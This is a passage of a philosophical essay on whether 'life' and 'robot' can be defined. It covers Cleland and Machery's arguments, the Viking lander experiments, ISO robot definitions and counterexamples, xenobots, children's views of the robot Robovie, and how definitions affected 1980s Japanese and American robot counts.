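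The comparison with water also has a weakness. Early descriptions of water listed how it looked, tasted and behaved, whereas Knuuttila and Loettgers point out that definitions of life draw on developed theories such as thermodynamics and evolutionary biology. Some generalisations about life therefore have support from outside biology. The astrophysicist Sara Seager, for example, argues that all life on Earth gives off gases, and that basic chemistry suggests any other biochemistry would do the same. The claim that all life uses DNA rests on a single line of descent, so the N = 1 problem is much worse for it.

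*Life's mechanism* (2020) makes an even stronger claim, that the standard objections to defining life, including this one, are either irrelevant or no longer an obstacle. I think that goes too far. We can infer from physics that every organism needs a source of energy, but so does a refrigerator. The claims we can most safely extend to unknown life tend to be true of many lifeless things as well, so they help little in finding a sufficient condition for life.

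The second premise, that life is a natural kind, is unproven. Alvarado's evidence about translation shows that people use "life" as if it named a natural kind, but he grants that it might name none, or more than one. If "life" is like "jade", a single name for two different things, biologists will find neither a single theory of life nor a single definition. The historian of science Evelyn Fox Keller has argued that life is not a natural kind because the question of what life is belongs to a particular period of history. That is a weak reason, because the question of what electrons are also has a history.

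Finally, a premature definition could be wrong without doing any harm. The chemists of the 1780s had grown up with the doctrine that water was an element, and they still overturned it. The history of water therefore gives little support to the claim that a definition would blind researchers. Cleland needs a case in which a definition of life misled an experiment, and she thinks the search for life on Mars provided one.

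### What scientists use definitions for

Knuuttila and Loettgers make a different objection to the first premise. They agree that nobody has found necessary and sufficient conditions for life, but they doubt that most scientists who define life are looking for any. They distinguish three other uses of definitions.

Some definitions of life summarize a theory. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and his colleagues define life in terms of autonomous agents that reproduce themselves, while John Dupré and Maureen O'Malley define it in terms of collaboration, in which lineages of organisms take part in shared metabolism. Viruses count as alive under the second definition but not the first. Knuuttila and Loettgers think the two could still be partly complementary, as conflicting scientific models often are, because each draws attention to something the other neglects.

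Other definitions help researchers from different fields work together. The biochemist Daniel Koshland listed seven "pillars" of life, including energy, regeneration and "improvisation", by which he meant adaptation through mutation and selection. The pillars are too general to show whether an unfamiliar object is alive, but a physicist and a geneticist can each connect them to their own work. Knuuttila and Loettgers interpret the NASA definition in the same way, and they note that Steven Benner, who defends the definition, denies that it gives necessary and sufficient conditions.

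A third group, which they call diagnostic definitions, tells scientists what signs of life to look for when they cannot examine the organisms themselves. Leonardo Bich and Sara Green have similarly defended operational definitions because laboratory researchers can build and test what such definitions describe. The biologist Lucas Mix has argued for using several provisional definitions side by side, so that researchers can at least say which one they mean.

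These replies show that a definition of life can be useful without being exact, but scientists may still sometimes aim for exactness. Biologists have rejected definitions for excluding mules or including fire, and these objections are reasonable only if the definition is meant to sort cases correctly. Benner can ignore some counterexamples because he has said what his definition is for, but many researchers have not said what theirs are for.

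Scientists also disagree about whether defining life is worth the effort. In *Defining Life* (2026), Kofman, Adami and colleagues published the email exchange from the survey of 68 definitions. They report disagreement about the definition of life and even about "the possibility or utility of a definition". They argue that such an exchange is at least as valuable as a formal paper written from one point of view. If so, a definition can be worth proposing even if nobody adopts it, because it gives other researchers something specific to dispute.

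### Machery's dilemma

The philosopher Edouard Machery reaches a conclusion like Cleland's, but his argument does not depend on whether life is a natural kind. In *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life* (2011), he argues that people who try to define life must mean either the everyday concept or a scientific one. He claims that defining the everyday concept is impossible and that defining the scientific concept is pointless.

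Machery thinks researchers often confuse the everyday concept of life with theoretical ones. Suppose one biologist proposes a theoretical definition and another objects that it excludes mules. The objection works only if both already agree that mules are alive. This agreement cannot come from their theories, because those differ, so Machery infers that it comes from the everyday concept.

Machery's case against defining the everyday concept of life is mainly psychological. If people understood "murder" through a definition, such as "kill intentionally" plus further conditions, they should take longer to process "murder" than "kill", but experiments found no difference. He adds that the leading theories of concepts, such as prototype and exemplar theories, do not require a concept to have necessary features. Some concepts, such as that of a prime number, do have definitions, but people who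 have those concepts can usually state the definition, and nobody can do this for life.

Even if people do not use a definition to judge what is alive, someone could still look for one that matches their judgements. Machery replies that one would probably have to dismiss many of those judgements as mistakes to make the rest fit. One could choose which to dismiss in several ways, each leading to a different definition, and would have no good reason to prefer any of them.

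*Life's mechanism* challenges his general claim that even simple words such as "dog" resist definition. Its definition of "dog" excludes the grey wolf and identifies dogs "with a high degree of confidence", though it admits that the definition is long-winded and relies on outside information. This is a good defense of working definitions. But a theoretical definition must have no exceptions, and dogs and wolves can interbreed, so some of their descendants will be hard to classify.

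Beisbart and Reuter, in *What Is the Folk Concept of Life?*, tested the everyday concept in four studies of adults. When they asked 102 people to name features of living things, the most common answers were growth, breathing, reproduction and nutrition, and only about one in ten mentioned cells or similar materials. But when they asked another group what percentage of living species have various features, about two-thirds answered 100% for being made of cells, compared with about half for growth and for reproduction. A third group said they would be more surprised by a living species without cells than by one without any other feature.

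In the final study, people read about a newly found or newly made thing that lacked one of three features: cells, reproduction or nutrition. On average, they agreed that a thing was alive even if it did not reproduce or did not take up nutrition. They were divided about things without cells, which 52% were inclined to call alive and 36% were not.

The result that no feature was clearly necessary fits Machery's view, but Beisbart and Reuter suggest an explanation for it that challenges his dilemma. They propose that people recognise living things by obvious features such as growth, while assuming that life has an underlying nature for scientists to discover. If they are right, the everyday concept depends partly on what scientists find, and a discovery could settle what people ordinarily mean by "life".

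The evidence for this is suggestive at best. In the last three studies, Beisbart and Reuter excluded about half of the participants, some of them for saying that fewer than 90% of living species are made of atoms. Among all participants in the second study, only 52% thought that every living species is made of cells. Excluding people whose answers conflict with current science makes it more likely that those who remain will defer to scientists.

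Machery allows that scientists might succeed in defining life, but objects that they would end up with several definitions. Researchers who study the origin of life want a definition broad enough to cover things simpler than any modern cell. Researchers who try to create life in computers have reason to want a stricter one, because critics would not be impressed by a program that met an easy standard. An evolutionary definition suits a laboratory where chemists can watch molecules evolve, but not a short mission to another planet. Machery calls this the "embarrassment of riches" and asks which of the definitions would tell us what life is.

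He considers several ways to choose:

- The everyday concept could decide between the definitions. But they are likely to disagree about exactly the cases that the everyday concept leaves unclear, and it is odd to judge a scientific definition by a concept that scientists have set aside as inadequate.
- A thing could count as alive only if it meets every definition. The definitions might then agree only on the obvious cases, where nobody needed help.
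- A thing could count as alive if it meets at least one definition. This gives up on finding a set of conditions that every living thing meets.
- Each discipline could use its own definition. Machery has some sympathy with this proposal, but says that it concedes his main point, because there would still be no way to decide between the definitions.

The last proposal is better than Machery allows. He himself says that researchers want a definition of life so that they can decide unclear cases, separate essential features from merely typical ones, and know what to build or look for. A definition that did this for astrobiologists would still be useful even if computer scientists used another. Biologists already use several definitions of "species" for different groups of organisms and different questions, and few think defining the term was a waste of time. Machery's argument gives good reason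 to doubt that there is one scientific definition of life, but that is a much weaker conclusion than that defining life is pointless.

However, if researchers in artificial life write their own definition of life, they can write one that their programs meet. Someone who then reads that scientists have created life will probably not realise that the word has a special meaning in that field. The same problem would arise if ethicists who think that all living things deserve moral consideration borrowed a definition that chemists had written for laboratory use.

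### Life as a property cluster

Some philosophers accept that life has no necessary and sufficient conditions but still regard it as a natural kind. A proposal from 2018 treats it as a modified version of Richard Boyd's property clusters. On this view, a group of things forms a natural kind when:

1. its members share a family of features that tend to occur together,
2. the family of features is stable in Matthew Slater's sense, so the features do not just happen to occur together, and
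3. the category plays some useful role in science.

The 2018 proposal, like Slater's account, does not require Boyd's causal mechanism. It leaves the mechanism out because living things are so varied that a single one seems unlikely. It also allows a category to be useful in ways other than supporting predictions, which Slater's account does not. For instance, the category of living things might guide chemists trying to build a cell, or mark out what biologists study.

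This approach handles borderline cases well. Viruses and prions have some features in the cluster and lack others, so their doubtful status is expected and does not count against the approach. The approach also fits the common view that life emerged from chemistry in small steps. Finally, it lets biologists add a feature to the cluster without admitting that they had been talking about the wrong thing.

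The philosopher Mark Bedau objects that a cluster view ends explanation too soon, because it does not explain why these features belong together and not others. Supporters reply that a theory of natural kinds only has to distinguish natural groups from arbitrary ones, such as the things in someone's wardrobe, and that biologists can explain the rest. The reply is fair, but the view then explains less than Boyd's account, as Slater's does. The third condition is also permissive. If a category need not support predictions, studying some of its members may teach us little about the others, and being able to learn about them in this way was the main reason for caring about natural kinds.

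The N = 1 problem affects this view too. To know whether the features of life form a stable cluster, biologists would need to know whether those features would occur together under different conditions. But all known organisms inherited many of them from the same ancestor, LUCA. Metabolism, cells and genes may go together because life requires all three or only because LUCA had all three, and biologists cannot tell which by studying only Earth's organisms.

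### Life as a single lineage

Carlos Mariscal and W. Ford Doolittle start from shared ancestry. As Alvarado summarises their proposal, life is a particular thing, the lineage that began with LUCA, rather than a general type of thing. "Life", with a capital L, is then a name, like "the Habsburgs". People belong to the Habsburg family through descent and marriage, so nobody has to find a set of traits that all Habsburgs share.

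The proposal settles many of the standard cases. Mules, dormant spores and the typhus bacterium all belong to Life because of their ancestry. So does Sukunaarchaeum, however little metabolism it has, because it is an archaeon. Salt crystals, fires and Tierra's programs do not belong. The status of viruses becomes a historical question, which is hard to answer because viruses probably arose more than once and some may be older than LUCA. But biologists have methods for investigating ancestry and none for determining whether a virus is "really" alive.

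The proposal avoids the N = 1 problem because it involves no claim about life in general, but this is also its main drawback. Cells found swimming, feeding and dividing on another planet would not be part of Life if they had a separate origin, whereas microbes that had reached Mars on a meteorite from Earth would be. An astrobiologist asking whether we are alone in the universe is asking about both, and would need another word for what they have in common, which would bring back the original problem. If the lineage begins with LUCA, its ancestors would not be part of Life either, although they must have been very similar to it.

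Ancestry also does not distinguish the living from the dead, since a mule and its carcass have the same parents. Mariscal and Doolittle's proposal identifies the lineage biologists study, but doctors and vets need another way to determine whether something is alive.

### The Viking landers

In 1976 NASA landed two Viking spacecraft on Mars, each carrying three experiments to detect the metabolism of microbes. The most discussed experiment, Labeled Release, added a few drops of nutrient solution containing radioactive carbon to a soil sample. Any microbes that consumed the nutrients should have given off radioactive gas. Before adding nutrients to a control sample, the lander heated it to about 160 °C, which should have killed any microbes.

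The fresh soil gave off radioactive gas at both landing sites, and the heated soil gave off almost none. Before the mission, scientists would have regarded this as a sign of life. But a second dose of nutrients did not produce the new burst of gas expected from a growing colony. In another experiment, the soil released oxygen as soon as it became damp, even after heating, which suggested a chemical reaction. The third experiment looked for microbes that build organic matter from gases in the air, and found only weak signals. A separate instrument searched the soil for organic compounds and found none that scientists attributed to Mars.

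Most scientists concluded that reactive chemicals in the soil had broken down the nutrients. Gilbert Levin, who designed the Labeled Release experiment, maintained until his death in 2021 that it had detected life. In 2008 the Phoenix lander found perchlorates in Martian soil. These salts can destroy organic compounds when heated, and the Viking instrument had heated its samples. Its failure to find organic compounds is therefore weaker evidence against life than it seemed in 1976.

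To settle their dispute, Levin and his critics needed to know more about the sample, as with the prospector's nugget. They didn't need a definition of life, because they could agree that anything with a metabolism is alive and still disagree about whether microbes or salts had produced the gas.

A definition had more influence on the choice of experiments. According to Knuuttila and Loettgers, Cleland blames the mission's problems on misguided definitions of life. The landers looked for metabolism because scientists expected living things to have one. But that very general expectation does not imply that Martian microbes would eat the particular nutrients on board, or survive being soaked in water after a lifetime in very dry soil. Those assumptions came from experience with microbes on Earth. A team with no definition of life would still have had to choose what to put in the solution, and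 would probably have made similar choices.

Cleland recommends that scientists look for anomalies, things that resemble known life in some ways but are neither clearly living nor clearly lifeless. This is sensible advice for interpreting results like Viking's, since it discourages researchers from ending an investigation as soon as a result fails to match their expectations of life. But scientists still need some idea of what life is like to judge whether an anomaly resembles it, and some knowledge of ordinary chemistry to recognise one. Knuuttila and Loettgers think the lack of a broader theoretical approach that included Mars's inorganic chemistry was at least as important at Viking as any definition.

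They see that broader approach in the search for life on planets around other stars, where no lander can collect soil. Astronomers study the starlight that passes through a planet's atmosphere, because each gas absorbs particular wavelengths. They look for gases such as oxygen and methane, assuming that living things have a metabolism whose waste products would collect in the air. This is a diagnostic definition, and nobody supposes it is sufficient, since rocks and sunlight can produce both gases without organisms. Much of the work is therefore modelling the planet's temperature, geology and atmosphere to find out how much of each gas it would have if nothing lived there.

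## Definitions of robot and their counterexamples

Biologists and engineers have not agreed on definitions of "life" and "robot". Biologists may still discover what life is, but engineers cannot expect a similar discovery about robots, because they design the machines and already know how they work.

The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, a 1920 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek about a factory that makes artificial workers. Čapek's brother Josef suggested calling them robots, from *robota*, the Czech word for the forced labour that serfs owed their lords. The workers look like people, and the factory mixes them from a substance that behaves like living matter, so the first robots were closer to synthetic organisms than to machines.

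Forty years later, people were using the word for a machine that looked nothing like a person but did a factory worker's job. In 1961, General Motors installed the Unimate, a heavy programmable arm, at a plant in New Jersey, where it unloaded hot metal castings. Joseph Engelberger, whose company Unimation built it, later said, "I can't define a robot, but I know one when I see one."

People who identify robots without a definition do not always choose the same machines. The news site Robohub asked its readers which things were robots and received 78 responses. Most said driverless trucks are robots (89%) and washing machines are not (79%), but only 65% said AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is not a robot. These readers chose to take part and presumably follow robotics, so the general public might be more divided. People who work with the machines disagree too. A representative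 of the Canadian union Unifor told VICE that an unmanned autonomous vehicle is not a robot, because a robot has multiple arms. But the European robotics association euRobotics counts driverless cars as robots on its page *What is a robot*.

### The ISO definition

The most widely used definition of a robot comes from ISO 8373, the robotics vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The current edition, *Robotics* (2021), defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" whose purpose is locomotion, manipulation or positioning.

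A robot can be defined as a **programmed** machine, meaning one that follows stored instructions. This excludes an electric drill, because the person holding it controls its movements, but it may not exclude very old machines. The Writer, a mechanical boy that the Swiss watchmaker Pierre Jaquet-Droz completed in the 1770s, moves its quill with a stack of shaped discs. It is effectively programmable, since its owner can reset a wheel to make it write a different text of up to 40 characters.

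**Actuated mechanism.** A robot has a source of power that makes its parts move. This rules out pure software, such as AlphaGo, and exoskeletons that support their wearers with springs alone. The International Electrotechnical Commission defines a robot much more broadly, as a "programmable device capable of carrying out a series of actions automatically", which would include a washing machine.

ISO requires a robot to have **a degree of autonomy**, and defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". The Writer does not qualify because it senses nothing. A factory arm that repeats the same weld all day barely qualifies. It may not sense the car in front of it, but sensors in its joints measure its own position, and its controller corrects any error. ISO says the degree of autonomy can be evaluated by the quality of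 a machine's decisions and its independence from people, but sets no minimum, so its definition of a robot is as vague as the term "autonomy".

**Locomotion, manipulation or positioning.** A robot must move itself or something else. A wall thermostat senses the temperature and switches the heating on without help, but it doesn't move itself or anything else.

Each clause excludes something, but an automatic sliding door still satisfies all of them. A small computer runs the door's motor. The door detects people approaching, opens, waits, and stops if someone is in the way, all to position itself correctly. ISO's examples of robot structures are manipulators, mobile platforms and wearable robots, and the panels of a double sliding door arguably form a manipulator, which ISO defines as an arrangement of segments that are jointed or slide relative to one another.

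The sliding door would not have qualified as a robot under the previous edition, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2012), which required a robot to be programmable in at least two axes (directions in which it can move or turn). Each panel of the door has only one. The 2012 edition also described a manipulator as something for grasping or moving objects. The 2021 edition dropped both conditions.

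ISO had a good reason to reconsider the number of axes, because its 2012 definition of a robot conflicted with one of its own examples. ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots* (1994) used "robot" as shorthand for a reprogrammable factory manipulator with three or more axes. The 2012 edition extended the word to service robots, such as cleaning machines, and lowered the minimum to two axes, but kept three for industrial robots. A factory manipulator with two axes and some autonomy therefore met the general definition of a robot, yet ISO listed the two-axis industrial manipulator as a "robotic device", its term for machines that don't fully qualify as robots. Removing the number of axes from the general definition resolved this conflict but created the problem with the door.

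The automatic door is a counterexample if ISO meant to give sufficient conditions for being a robot. But ISO wrote the vocabulary for people who draft robotics standards, and they are unlikely to apply a robot safety standard to a supermarket entrance, so the definition works for them as an operational one. Similarly, the 1994 edition's exclusion of all domestic robots did no harm, because that edition covered only machines used in manufacturing.

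ISO is now revising the vocabulary again. Its December 2025 draft, *Robotics* (2025), keeps the wording of the 2021 definition and adds notes on sorting robots by mechanical structure and by intended use (industrial, service or medical). It also defines humanoid robots as robots "with body, head and limbs, looking and moving like a human". According to a note, moving includes both travelling on lower limbs and handling things with upper ones. A machine with a head and two arms on a wheeled base therefore seems not to be a humanoid robot, although many companies sell such machines as humanoids.

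Voting on the draft of ISO's *Robotics* closed on 1 May 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry. National standards bodies vote on such drafts, and a new standard needs approval from at least 75% of those voting. ISO lists the 2021 edition as the published standard, marked "to be revised".

### Automated guided vehicles

An automated guided vehicle (AGV) carries goods around a factory or warehouse along a fixed route, often by following a line on the floor. ISO's vocabulary describes AGVs without stating whether they are robots. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), a trade body that compiles the best-known robot statistics, decided that they are not. IFR's *World Robotics* explains that an AGV "lacks the autonomy to determine its own path or navigate without external guidance".

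Most factory arms do not determine their own path either. A programmer gives a welding arm its path, and the arm repeats it. The arm keeps the path in its memory, while the AGV needs markers in its surroundings, but arms can need carefully arranged surroundings too. *An Overview of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (Gevarter, 1982) notes that arms with only internal sensors require very careful positioning of the workpiece, sometimes with expensive equipment to hold it in place. If depending on such help disqualifies the AGV, it should also disqualify a welding arm with only internal sensors, which is a very typical robot.

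The IFR's rule may still be useful, because vehicles that plan their own routes are a newer product than AGVs, and companies that buy or sell them want separate figures. That is a reason to count the two separately, but it does not show that only one of them is a robot.

### Sense, think, act

Many roboticists prefer a shorter definition of a robot as a machine that senses the world, thinks and acts. The engineer Michael Milford gave VICE this definition but noted that an air conditioner does all three, so he added that the machine must act "in some physical/mechanical way". This requirement excludes a program that only displays text, but it hardly excludes the air conditioner, which drives a compressor and a fan and often swings its slats from side to side.

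The definition includes air conditioners, which almost nobody calls robots, and excludes machines that engineers have called robots for decades. A stricter standard for thinking could exclude the air conditioner, which only compares the temperature with a setting, but it would also exclude a welding arm that replays a stored path. If the arm has only internal sensors, it does not sense the world around it either. According to a 1980 *Business Week* table that Gevarter reprinted, about a third of the robots in American factories were "pick-and-place" machines, whose arms moved at full speed until they hit a mechanical stop.

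The engineers who like this definition are mostly interested in what robots could become, and for them it summarizes the research problems of perception, planning and control well. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Exploratory Workshop on the Social Impacts of Robotics* (1982), a report for the US Congress, traced the disagreement to the two origins of robotics. Those who saw robots as an extension of factory automation thought the technology was nearly mature, while some computer scientists thought it was still at an early stage because they were waiting for machines that could perceive, move around and solve problems.

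### Richards and Smart's definition

For legal discussions, the lawyer Neil Richards and the roboticist William Smart proposed defining a robot as a constructed system that displays both physical and mental agency but is not alive in the biological sense. The machine only has to seem to an observer to have agency, so people can decide whether a vacuum cleaner is a robot without first settling whether any machine really thinks.

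The drawback is that the category then depends on the observer. Someone who had never seen an automatic door might well think that it had noticed them and decided to let them in. After using it for a week, the same person would see only a door with a sensor. Under a literal reading of the definition, the door would have stopped being a robot, although it had not changed. Richards and Smart could specify a well-informed observer, but someone who knows exactly how a machine works may not see mental agency in it, whatever the machine.

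The last condition may also exclude the characters for whom the word was invented, since Čapek's robots were arguably alive. This is a weak objection to a definition meant for modern law, but it shows how much the word's meaning has changed.

The table shows how four definitions classify the standard test cases. "Sense-think-act" omits Milford's addition, and the washing machine is a modern one that weighs its load and adjusts the water.

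| Case | ISO 2012 | ISO 2021 | Sense-think-act | Richards and Smart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing machine | Not a robot | Unclear | Robot | Unclear |
| Thermostat | Not a robot | Not a robot | Robot | Not a robot |
| Blind welding arm | Robot | Robot | Not a robot | Unclear |
| Automated guided vehicle | Unclear | Unclear | Robot | Robot |
| Self-driving car | Robot | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| Software bot | Not a robot | Not a robot | Unclear | Not a robot |
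| Powered exoskeleton | Unclear | Robot | Robot | Unclear |
| Teleoperated arm | Not a robot | Not a robot | Not a robot | Robot |

It is unclear whether a washing machine is a robot under the 2021 definition, because ISO does not define "manipulation". If tumbling clothes in a drum counts as manipulation, the machine probably qualifies. The 2012 definition excluded it because a drum turns on only one axis.

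ISO changed its classification of powered exoskeletons without any change in their design. In 2012 it listed "power assist device" as an example of a robotic device rather than a robot, although it counted a "personal mobility assist robot" as a robot. The 2021 edition has an entry for wearable robots, which provide an assistive force to the wearer. It is still debatable whether such a machine works "without human intervention", since a motor that helps someone stand up normally waits until they start to stand.

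Only the self-driving car is a robot under all four definitions, but the IFR leaves it out of its robot statistics. The IFR treats passenger transport as part of the car industry, which it does not represent.

### Teleoperated machines

A person controls a teleoperated machine from a distance, in real time. ISO gives the teleoperated manipulator as an example of a robotic device rather than a robot, because a machine whose operator decides every movement has no autonomy. Haidegger (2021), in *Taxonomy and Standards in Robotics*, also requires a certain degree of autonomy but still allows a robot to be "pre-programmed, teleoperated or carrying out computations to make decisions". Richards and Smart include teleoperated machines too, since their definition does not depend on where the apparent agency comes from.

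ISO's vocabulary is not entirely consistent. The 2025 draft defines teleoperation as the remote control of the motion of a robot, with bomb disposal and surgery among its examples. That definition would apply to nothing if remote control stopped a machine from being a robot. The 2012 edition has a similar tension, because it lists teleoperated devices as robotic devices but "surgery robot" as a kind of robot.

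Most of this conflict can be removed by classifying a machine by what it can do, rather than what it is doing at the moment. Biologists count a dormant spore as alive because it has the capacity for metabolism, and a machine that can do some tasks alone could likewise remain a robot while someone steers it. ISO seems to take this view when it notes that mobile robots can also have the means for remote control. Some surgical machines pass this test, including Robodoc, which surgeons first used on patients in the 1990s. It cut a cavity for a hip implant by following a plan based on a scan, while the surgeon stood by with a stop button.

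The da Vinci system is a harder case. Its arms copy the movements of the surgeon's hands, while its computer scales these movements down and filters out tremor. The filtering happens without the surgeon's intervention, so it could count as a small degree of autonomy. But ISO's definition concerns the ability to perform intended tasks, and the tasks here are cutting and stitching, which the surgeon does. On this reading, ISO and the FDA agree that the system is not a robot, and ISO's term "robotic device" is close to the FDA's "robotically-assisted surgical device".

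That classification could change with the software. If the manufacturer added a function that tied a knot automatically, the same arms could perform one task on their own. ISO refers to a technical report on ways to measure the autonomy of medical equipment, but someone would still have to decide how much autonomy makes a machine a robot.

Humanoids for the home raise the same question. In October 2025, 1X opened orders for NEO, a humanoid intended for household chores. The company planned to have employees steer it remotely, with the owner's permission, through chores it had not yet learned. If NEO can do some chores alone, it is a robot under ISO's definition even while an employee is steering it. A humanoid that depended on a remote worker for everything would not be a robot, and so not a humanoid robot, however human it looked. Companies can also use recordings of remote sessions to train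 their machines, so a robotic device might become a robot through updates after a household buys it.

Who controls a machine at a given moment matters more to a buyer than whether it is called a robot. A buyer told that a robot will fold the laundry probably does not expect a stranger to look around the bedroom through its cameras. ISO's classification would not reveal this, because it is based on capacity, and a machine with enough autonomy to count as a robot can still have a human operator for most of the day. The draft's terms for operating modes are more informative. In autonomous mode, the machine works without direct human intervention; in manual mode, an operator controls it directly; and in semi-autonomous mode, a program and a person control it together, and either may override the other.

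### Xenobots

In 2020 the computer scientists Sam Kriegman and Josh Bongard and the biologists Douglas Blackiston and Michael Levin described small moving objects made entirely of frog cells. The objects became known as xenobots, after the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*.

The team began with a computer simulation that generated random arrangements of two kinds of block, one passive and one that contracted rhythmically. It kept the arrangements that travelled furthest, varied them and repeated the process over many generations. Blackiston then built some of the best designs by hand from the cells of frog embryos, using skin cells for the passive blocks and heart muscle cells for the contracting ones. The xenobots were less than a millimetre across. They crept along the bottom of a dish and survived for about a week on the nutrients already in their cells.

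Xenobots fit some of ISO's clauses well. They move, and ISO's draft allows an actuator to convert any form of energy into motion, which seems to include heart muscle. It is less clear that they have a "degree of autonomy." The first xenobots moved without help but showed little sign of adjusting their movement to what they sensed.

"Programmed" is the hardest part of the ISO definition to apply to a xenobot. ISO notes that a robot includes its control system, the hardware and software that control its behaviour, and a xenobot has no such system. Its designers could reply that its shape is its program, because a computer chose the arrangement of cells to produce a certain movement. But if a shape can be a program, the word "programmed" excludes very little. The folds of a paper aeroplane also determine how it flies, and someone may have chosen them carefully, yet nobody thinks the aeroplane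 is programmed.

Richards and Smart's definition excludes xenobots more directly, because they consist of living cells. The definition treats "robot" and "living thing" as exclusive categories, which was a safe assumption while engineers worked only with metal and plastic. Without the requirement that robots not be alive, the definition might need another way to exclude a trained dog. The word "constructed" would do that, since nobody assembles a dog, but it is less clear whether it would exclude an animal whose genes a laboratory had redesigned.

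Biologists can classify xenobots more easily than roboticists can. The cells come from frogs and have a normal metabolism, so hardly anyone would deny that they are alive. It is less clear whether a xenobot is an organism or only a lump of living tissue, but the same question arises for a culture of skin cells. Bongard correctly described xenobots as neither a traditional robot nor a known species of animal, but they could still be an unusual kind of robot, an unusual kind of organism, or both.

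### Whether children thought Robovie was alive

Some people are unsure whether ordinary robots are alive. The psychologist Peter Kahn and his colleagues studied this in 90 children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a wheeled humanoid about as tall as a young child. They talked and played a guessing game until an experimenter interrupted Robovie's turn and put it in a closet, while Robovie objected that this was unfair and said it was afraid of the dark. The researchers then interviewed each child for about 50 minutes.

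When the interviewers asked whether Robovie was a living being, 38% of the children, or about 34 of the 90, said it was in between living and not living, or that it fit neither category. Most children thought Robovie was intelligent, had feelings and could be a friend. They also thought it deserved fair treatment, but not that it should vote or be paid for its work, and they accepted that people could buy and sell it. The 15-year-olds attributed less to Robovie than the younger children did, although more than half of them still thought it had a mind and a social life.

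Kahn and his colleagues suggested that such robots may lead people to form a new category, neither alive nor lifeless. The answers are consistent with that, but also with a simpler explanation. Children may use "alive" partly for things that talk, want and fear, and partly for things that eat and grow. Robovie appeared to talk, want and fear but not to eat or grow, so a child with only these two familiar ideas could sensibly answer "in between". The drop in such attributions among the older children would also be expected if biology lessons taught them to give more weight to eating and growing.

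Operators hidden in another room controlled Robovie's speech and movements throughout, because no robot of the time could have held such a conversation. When the children said that Robovie was intelligent, they were responding to the operators' intelligence. The study therefore shows more about how children regard a machine that behaves like a person than about how they regarded the robots of the time. It does not show that Robovie was a borderline case of life, because the children did not know about the operators.

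### How definitions change robot counts

Around 1980, American politicians and manufacturers worried that Japan had far more robots than the United States. The size of the gap depended heavily on the definition of "robot". The Office of Technology Assessment reported estimates ranging from 3,000 to over 47,000 robots in Japan.

Japan's 1979 industrial standard listed six classes of industrial robot. The simplest were manual manipulators, which a person operates directly, and fixed-sequence robots, which repeat a series of steps that users cannot easily change. American industry generally followed the Robot Institute of America, a trade association whose definition excluded both classes by requiring a robot to be "reprogramable" and multifunctional. The U.S. International Trade Commission also left these classes out of a study it began in 1983.

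Gevarter's report puts the number of robots in Japan at about 77,000 at the end of 1980, counting all six classes. Its table for the end of 1979 leaves out the two simplest classes and lists 14,000 robots in Japan and 3,255 in the United States.

The two Japanese figures are a year apart, so some of the difference comes from growth. Japanese companies produced 19,870 robots in 1980. Subtracting all of these from the 77,000, ignoring exports and scrapped machines, leaves about 57,000 for the end of 1979. The broad definition therefore gave Japan roughly four times as many robots as the narrow one. Japan's lead over the United States was about 4 to 1 under the narrow definition, but comparing the broad Japanese figure with the narrow American one would have made it look like about 18 to 1.

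Production figures for 1980 show where the extra machines came from:

| Class of robot | Units made in Japan, 1980 | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual manipulator | 1,940 | 13 |
| Fixed sequence | 13,440 | 104 |
| Variable sequence | 1,340 | 43 |
| Playback (repeats movements that a person has taught it) | 2,030 | 71 |
| Numerically controlled | 990 | 97 |
| Intelligent (uses sensing to determine its actions) | 130 | 10 |

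The two classes that Americans left out made up 77% of the units but only 35% of the value. Including them made sense for measuring how far Japanese factories had automated simple handling, but it would have badly misled anyone who wanted to know who led in advanced robots. Even by the narrow count, Japan had more than two-thirds of the world total of 20,268, so the American worry did not depend on which definition was used.

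The narrow definition was not exact either. It included variable-sequence robots but excluded fixed-sequence robots, and the difference was whether users could change the sequence "easily". American pick-and-place machines were borderline cases, because workers reprogrammed them by moving their mechanical stops.

Today the IFR reduces such problems by basing its statistics for every country on ISO's definitions. In September 2026 it reported that a record 5 million industrial robots were in operation worldwide in 2025. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) explains how the IFR counts them. The count excludes robotic devices and "dedicated" robots, such as the loading equipment on some machine tools, which are controlled by a larger machine. It includes robots that handle silicon wafers, because they have their own control systems. For most countries the IFR estimates the number in operation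 by adding up the last 12 years of installations, rather than by checking which robots still work. This method assumes that every robot stops working after 12 years, although a study in 2000 suggested that the true average might be nearer 15.

The IFR's separate statistics on service and medical robots follow different rules. They exclude most drones, and they exclude military machines because the IFR promotes the peaceful use of robots. They include robotic devices for some purposes, particularly where the law forbids autonomy or the job requires little of it. The da Vinci system can therefore appear in the figures for surgery even if it is not a robot by ISO's definition. A remote-controlled crawler built to find survivors in collapsed buildings counts, but a similar crawler built to inspect sewers does not. A home humanoid that depended entirely on a remote worker could count as a machine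 for helping disabled people, but not as one for household chores.

The IFR counts some machines twice. If a factory buys a self-navigating platform with an arm on top, the arm counts as an industrial robot and the platform as a service robot. An industrial-style arm that mixes drinks in a bar also appears in both sets of statistics, so adding the two totals would overstate the number of machines.

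These rules are reasonable for a trade body that wants to inform its own industry, and the IFR states them openly. But other people who use the figures can misinterpret them if they haven't read the rules. Müller warns that the Japanese figures have a break between 2000 and 2001, when the statistics moved to internationally agreed definitions. An economist who compared figures from before and after that break could mistake the change of definition for a change in the number of robots.

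## Whether category boundaries are discovered or chosen

Around 1980, Japan had roughly four times as many robots under its own broad definition as under the narrow American one. This suggests that people choose the boundary of "robot". But some choices are clearly worse than others. For example, a count of robots that included bicycles would not be useful. Plato compared good classification to cutting up an animal at its joints. Philosophers still disagree about whether the world has natural divisions of this kind, and whether there is only one set of them.

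### One true division or many

Strict realists hold that there is one true way to divide the world into kinds, and that scientists are gradually finding it. The chemical elements are their best evidence. Chemists with very different aims all use the same list of elements, which would be hard to explain if the boundaries were only conventions.

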